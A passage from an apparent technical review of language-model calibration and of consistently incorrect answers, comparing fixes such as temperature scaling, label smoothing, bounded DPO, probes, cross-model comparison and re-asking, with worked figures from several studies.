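| 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

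As with the earlier division by 2.5, only the confidence changes, so the flip rate and the consistently incorrect share stay the same. PopDebias can change the answer because it gives each option a different weight.

To fit the temperature, the tester takes questions with known answers and chooses the T that gives the right options the highest average log-probability. The same T applies to every question, so questions with the same logits still get the same confidence scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them the logits are 4, 1, 0 and 0, and it gets 40 right. On the other 40 the logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and it gets 17 right. The 20 errors in the first group are all consistently incorrect.

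| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first group (67% right) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Confidence, second group (42.5% right) | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ECE | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers at 0.90 or above | 20 | 0 |
| Consistently incorrect answers in the first group | 20 | 20 |

The calibration error almost disappears, and so do the errors with confidence above 0.90. But the 20 consistent errors still share the highest confidence with 40 right answers. A person who checked only the 40 least confident answers would miss all 20 errors at either temperature.

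With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on the relative probabilities of the other options. Real consistent errors don't always rank as high as in this example, since the top option's lead tends to be smaller on them than on consistently correct answers. Letter probabilities therefore contain some information about these errors, but temperature scaling doesn't add any.

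A fitted temperature can also raise confidence, because the best T is below 1 when a model is underconfident on the fitting questions. Base Llama models without worked examples showed such underconfidence in a study by He and colleagues, and fixes for option order can produce it too. In the earlier example with 40 questions like the Australian one, prior correction gave every chosen option a probability of 0.5, although 60% of the answers were right. A temperature of 0.5 would almost eliminate the calibration error by raising that probability to 0.60, including for the 40 consistently incorrect answers.

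Fitting a temperature requires known answers, so He and colleagues propose calibrating a tuned model using its base model's probabilities, which takes only a few examples per task. Outsiders can't do this when the developer keeps the base model private.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

A model's confidence also depends on how the tester asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for all four options of each question.

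Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn in all six tuned models and with all three readouts. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Readout | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal scale | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The remedy is to let the model answer, then present its answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This changes only the confidence, because the model has already answered. On the verbal scale, it brought the average error below the base models' 0.34. The reduction in error ranged from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B with P(True) to 0.44 for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale. GPT-5.2, a closed model, also gave answers 0.08 to 0.22 more confidence when they appeared in its own turn than in the user's. On average, the open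 models showed the same pattern on arithmetic problems and on questions without options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident enough to give that answer. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, because for both kinds of stated confidence, one version refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the turn, though the remedy may work whether the turn or the wording is responsible.

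The ECE here can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only one option in four is right, so the four confidences should add up to about 100%. They added up to 198–315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the readout, and 135–243% in the user's. Lowering them all would reduce the ECE even if the model couldn't tell the options apart. Assigning 25% to every option would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. After the remedy, the average Brier score was slightly better than this for the verbal scale (0.18), but worse for P(True) (0.21) and the stated percentage (0.35).

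Some individual results are much better. Qwen3 4B's Brier score on the verbal scale fell from 0.48 to 0.06, which is possible only if its ratings separate right options from wrong ones. But the new score may be implausibly low. Together with the reported ECE of 0.13, it implies that the ratings could identify the right option on at least 83% of questions, but the model chose the right letter on only 73%.

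### Adding wrong answers to the prompt

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested whether showing a model plausible wrong answers improves its calibration. Six models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, first without options and then with the right answer and three wrong ones in shuffled order. GPT-4o mini generated the wrong answers. The models gave a confidence score with each answer.

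The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. It is only a rough guide because some models declined to answer many questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
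| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 84% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% → 44.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% → 44.0% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 86% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% → 45.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 82% |

Chhikara concludes that the answer options improve the match between confidence and accuracy by giving the model external constraints. But the match improved mainly because accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while confidence seems to have changed by 6 points at most. The method changes the answers by putting the right one in the prompt, so a person who doesn't know the answer can't use it. Multiple-choice tests already include the right answer among the options.

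The options also caused GPT-4o to get 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Each question appeared with its options in only one order, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would still make these errors if the options were reordered.

### Label smoothing and calibration-aware fine-tuning

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the target is a probability of 1 for the next token in the training text and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share β of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K tokens:

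target for the token in the text = 1 − β + β/K

target for every other token = β/K

With only four tokens and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct token's logit is about 3.6 higher than each of the others. With ordinary targets of 1 and 0, increasing this gap always lowers the loss on that example.

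In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with and without label smoothing. Smoothing lowered the models' calibration errors on MMLU and barely changed their accuracy. It helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang et al. propose that small models with large vocabularies are less able to concentrate their probability on one token, so smoothing has less overconfidence to prevent.

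Label smoothing changes the model's weights, so it can affect both confidence and answers. But it uses the same β for every example, so it doesn't target the questions the model gets wrong.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning includes calibration in the training objective, for example by penalising gaps between confidence and accuracy on questions with known answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 method of this kind by Xiao and colleagues. The Brier score illustrates what such a penalty can do. If a model can't distinguish between 100 questions and gets 70 of them right, giving them all a confidence of c costs on average:

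0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²

This is lowest when c is 0.7. The penalty therefore lowers excessive confidence on right and wrong answers alike, unless the model can find some difference between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. Training might teach the model such a difference, which a single temperature cannot do. Training can also change the model's answers.

### Bounded margins

As explained earlier, DPO keeps rewarding a larger margin m between the preferred and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues, in *The Alignment Paradox*, put a ceiling M on the margin that counts towards the loss:

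loss = log(1 + exp(−min(m, M)))

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once m exceeds M, widening the margin no longer lowers the loss, so training on that pair no longer pushes the model to become more certain.

The ceiling is meant to be lower when the starting model is unsure, falling from 3.8 when the entropy H is 0 to 1.4 when every token is equally likely. In practice it may not vary much. The starting version of Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and had an average entropy of 0.91 on the test questions, which gives a ceiling of about 3.5. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, there were 153 confident errors with standard DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the best variable ceiling, so most of the benefit in that test came from having a ceiling rather than from varying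 it.

In the main test, Mistral-7B answered the same factual questions as in the earlier comparison of base and tuned models. The table shows the number of confident errors it made, again with a threshold of 0.95.

| Passes over the preference data | Standard DPO | Bounded DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,615 | 1,615 | – |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | −2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | −14.7% |
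| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | −35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | −30.7% |

The 35.3% reduction is relative to standard DPO, which had added almost 800 confident errors by then. Bounded DPO made only 3.5% fewer confident errors than the starting model after eight passes and 8.4% fewer after ten. Bounded margins therefore mostly prevented new confident errors and removed few of those from earlier training, which included instruction tuning.

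Bounded DPO changes both answers and confidence. After eight passes, accuracy was 47.6% with the ceiling and 43.8% without it. Expected calibration error (ECE) still rose with more training, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. The benefit also depends on the model and the amount of training. With a single pass, the largest reduction across four starting models was 10.8%, and Qwen3-8B didn't benefit.

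Limiting the margin in DPO also leaves the other training stages unchanged. Huang and colleagues counted confident errors after each training stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1 8B. The count rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

### Defences when the model answers

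The same preprint tests five defences that don't require retraining.

| Defence | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | Tells the model to reply "I do not know" if it is unsure | The answer |
| Self-correction | Shows the model its answer and asks it to check | The answer |
| Voting | Samples several answers and takes the most common, or none if too few agree | The answer |
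| Layer contrast | Subtracts part of an earlier layer's logits from the final logits | The answer, the confidence or both |
| Entropy threshold | Withholds an answer when the token probabilities are too spread out | Neither, but the user gets no answer |

Huang and colleagues report that these defences removed at most 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of confident right answers. Some of this small effect may be noise, since a control run with no defence "removed" 3.7% of Mistral-7B's errors. The main table also includes two defences that fell below the 97% requirement, and it lists a retention figure for one model that the detailed results give for another.

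Without the rule, some defences remove far more errors, but they also lose many right answers. The cautious prompt removed 74.8% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors and lost 34.8% of its confident right answers. At those rates, on the full set of questions, it would remove about 1,320 of the model's 1,768 confident errors and lose about 1,790 of its 5,140 confident right answers. That might be worthwhile for some medical or legal uses. Self-correction on the DPO version of Tülu 3 removed 99.5% of the confident errors but kept only 1.9% of the right answers.

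Huang and colleagues also added a passage or database entry containing the right answer to Mistral-7B's prompts. This corrected 57.3% of the model's confident errors, in addition to the 10.7% that a change of format alone would have corrected. The remaining 32% stayed wrong.

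## Can consistently incorrect answers be detected?

Many methods for catching wrong answers sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. These methods can't detect a consistent error. If the question asks for Australia's capital, ten answers of "Sydney" get the same score as ten answers of "Canberra".

Semantic entropy is a common score of this kind. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups, so it is 0 when every sample means the same thing. Suppose every wrong answer in a test is unanimous, and so is a share u of the right ones. Each wrong answer then ties with the unanimous right answers and looks more certain than the others, which gives:

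AUROC = u/2

The agreement score cannot detect consistently incorrect answers better than chance, and it does worse than chance if any of the right answers vary. For example, if 92% of the right answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.46. Agreement across option orderings fails in the same way, because the model gives the same wrong answer under every ordering of a consistently incorrect question.

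Retrieved text can also cause a model to repeat a wrong answer. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, studied systems that look up information and add it to the prompt. When asked which pharaoh a temple honours, one system looked up Ramesses II instead of Seti I, and all five sampled answers said Ramesses II. In two such systems, 42% and 59% of errors showed no variation over five samples. Five matching samples are weak evidence of consistency, since a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row about a third of the time. Checks on the retrieved material still flagged most of the errors that didn't vary. Accepting an answer only when three different checks rated it low-risk raised accuracy from 70% to 92%, but fewer than 8% of answers passed.

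### Detectors tested on two kinds of error

*Too Consistent to Detect* compares four kinds of detector on inconsistent errors and on self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in all 15 samples. For each of four models, the researchers built two test sets with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions.

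The first detector is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the second is P(True), and the third is semantic entropy over ten samples. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's hidden states (its internal activations) to predict whether the answer is right. It must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The table shows each detector's AUROC.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, self-consistent errors | All models and datasets, self-consistent errors |
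|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to perform worse, because the experimenters sorted the errors by whether samples agreed, which is also what semantic entropy measures. Two of its eight values are slightly above 0.5, so the score must have varied a little even among the consistent errors.

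The probe was less accurate on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, but it still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 86% of the time when trained on questions from the same dataset. Faulty reference answers may account for part of the loss. If 10% of the answers labelled as self-consistent errors were actually correct, a perfect detector would score only 95% on this measure.

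A probe doesn't need disagreement because it seems to detect questions the model is likely to get wrong. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler probe for two reasoning models. It reads the hidden state just before the model answers. On four sets of factual questions, its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But when a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right ones higher only about 65% of the time. A low probe score can therefore indicate that Sydney may be wrong, but it is much less useful for choosing Canberra instead. The score also isn't always very low when the answer is wrong. When Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, it stated a confidence of 85, and the probe gave 0.67.

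### An audit of agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests how well agreement among samples works as a confidence score. Its data come from 53 people on a graduate computer science course ("runners"), who wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025. In the table, which covers the hard science questions of GPQA, an answer counts as wrong if most samples gave a wrong option.

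| Model | Wrong, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, among those | Confidently wrong for every runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 28% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least useful for filtering out errors. Keeping only its high-agreement answers would lower the error rate from 52% to 48%. The same filter helps GPT-4.1 mini much more, especially with chain-of-thought prompting. A smaller check on newer models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

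Filtering answers by agreement works better on easier material. On the finance questions that Zhang and colleagues used, keeping only answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 retains 90% of them and lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, though most of the wrong answers still pass the filter.

The last column of the table counts questions on which every runner got at least 80% agreement and at most 30% right answers. For GPT-4.1, this happened on 28% of the questions, and at least one runner got this result on 50%. The runners used different prompts, so many of these errors persisted across changes in wording as well as resampling. However, on average only two or three runners put the same question to the same model under the same conditions. A few of the questions also appear to have wrong answer keys.

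### What reordering adds to resampling

Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. In a separate control in the audit, two of the models answered 48 GPQA questions in the original option order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
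|---|---|---|
| Majority right, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority right, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
| Same majority answer in all three orders | 35% | 56% |
| Same wrong majority answer in all three orders | at least 6% | at least 17% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. GPT-4.1 can only have given the same right answer in all three orders if it was right in the shuffled order, so this happened on at most 39% of questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer in all three orders on at least 17%. These percentages are rough because there were only 48 questions.

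In another run with one fixed order, on what appear to be the same 48 questions, GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 63%. So for each model, at least a quarter of the questions had high agreement in one order but a different majority answer in another, and resampling alone would have made these answers look reliable.

Reordering the answer options needn't require more samples than resampling, because a tester can take five samples from each of four orderings instead of 20 from one. But reordering still misses many errors. At least 30% of the answers that GPT-4.1 kept in all three orders were wrong.

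The tester should also compare the orderings before combining them, since newly settled errors show only somewhat smaller margins afterwards.

### Using a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* uses this idea in a cross-model probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from its hidden states whether that answer is wrong. The two probes' error scores are then combined:

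combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The experimenters chose the λ between 0 and 1 that worked best on a separate set of questions. With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent SciQ errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both datasets, the gain over a probe trained on the same dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.08.

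They also tried four different second models on the self-consistent SciQ errors of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's hidden states added nothing. The large models may help mainly because they answer more questions correctly, and someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model could use its answer instead. The two 3-billion-parameter models also helped a little, though they can't have had that advantage over a larger model.

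### Do different models make the same errors?

Part of the evidence for using a second model comes from a comparison in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Evidence from multiple-choice tests seems to contradict this. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on MMLU in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models.

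The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, a second gets 40 of those wrong too, and they choose the same wrong option on 24. They match on 60% of their shared errors but on only 24% of the first model's errors. The smaller figure matters more for detection, since comparing the two models' answers would reveal a disagreement on the other 76 questions. The 9.6% is even lower because it counts only errors that Llama repeated in every sample. The questions in that comparison were also open-ended, so many more wrong answers were possible.

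Some of the matches on multiple-choice tests may not be shared mistakes. If a question's answer key is wrong, two strong models that both pick the right option will appear to share an error, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. A shared preference for certain letters would also produce matches when the options stay in a fixed order. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill followed the answer letters when the options rotated, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, the remaining pattern was marginal. The study examined which questions models get wrong rather than which wrong option they choose, but it is a good reason to reorder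 the options before comparing models.

Newer models from different companies also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

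The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The result for Opus could still be luck, given the small numbers. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions, as its accuracy suggests, each Claude model disagreed with it on more than half of the questions it got wrong. But a tester who flagged every disagreement would have to check 37% to 52% of all questions.

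The overlap was much greater on finance questions. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of the 4,264 cases the models had in common. The researchers compare this with the 45 expected if the models' errors were independent, but that figure seems to cover errors of any kind, of which the models shared 282. If each model were consistently wrong in about 5% of cases, or about 225, the two would share only about 12 such errors by chance. The 159 they did share would be about 70% of each model's consistent errors.

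Independence is a weak baseline, because some questions are hard for every model and each question can count several times. Comparing models' answers would still expose errors that only one model makes, and shared errors where the models chose different wrong answers, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that comparison doesn't detect consistent errors.

Looking for disagreement among models is a more promising way to detect wrong answers than taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so for about 90% of the majority's errors, some model had given the right answer. Disagreement could have flagged those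 errors, though flagging every question with a dissenting model would also flag many right answers, and the paper gives no rate for these false alarms.

### Asking again

A user who doubts an answer can also question the model further. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this with trivia questions without answer options. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 wrong, and all 81 answers were still wrong when the user asked once more. Tran then tried several next steps on these errors.

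| Next step | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| Asking again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Starting a fresh chat | 0 of 81 |
| Offering the reply "ABSTAIN" | 0 of 81 |
| Giving the right answer, in various wordings | 75–95% |

The model would be expected to repeat its first answer in the fresh chat, because the chat contained only the original question and Tran always took the model's most likely token. The request to answer again also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Larger samples from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-32B gave similar results, with these three steps repairing at most about 2% of persistent errors. None of the messages asked the model to reason step by step, which might have worked better.

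Telling Qwen2.5-7B "I think that's wrong" made its answers less stable but no more accurate. It corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers and abandoned 71 of its 119 right ones.

Letting the model abstain corrected no errors, but it worked as a crude way to detect them. The model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. About 90% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 58% before it could abstain, but it answered only a quarter of the questions.

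Asking again can also distort a probe's estimates. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it to new questions after the user had asked again. On persistent errors, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.32 on average. The rise was smaller for Llama 3 8B, and four other models showed no reliable rise. A probe trained on first answers is therefore safest to use on first answers.

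The high repair rate when the user gives the right answer doesn't show that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer instead, Qwen2.5-7B changed 77 of its 119 right answers. Retrieved text had similar effects in Tran's tests of four models. A sentence containing the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it repaired 2% to 12%. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.
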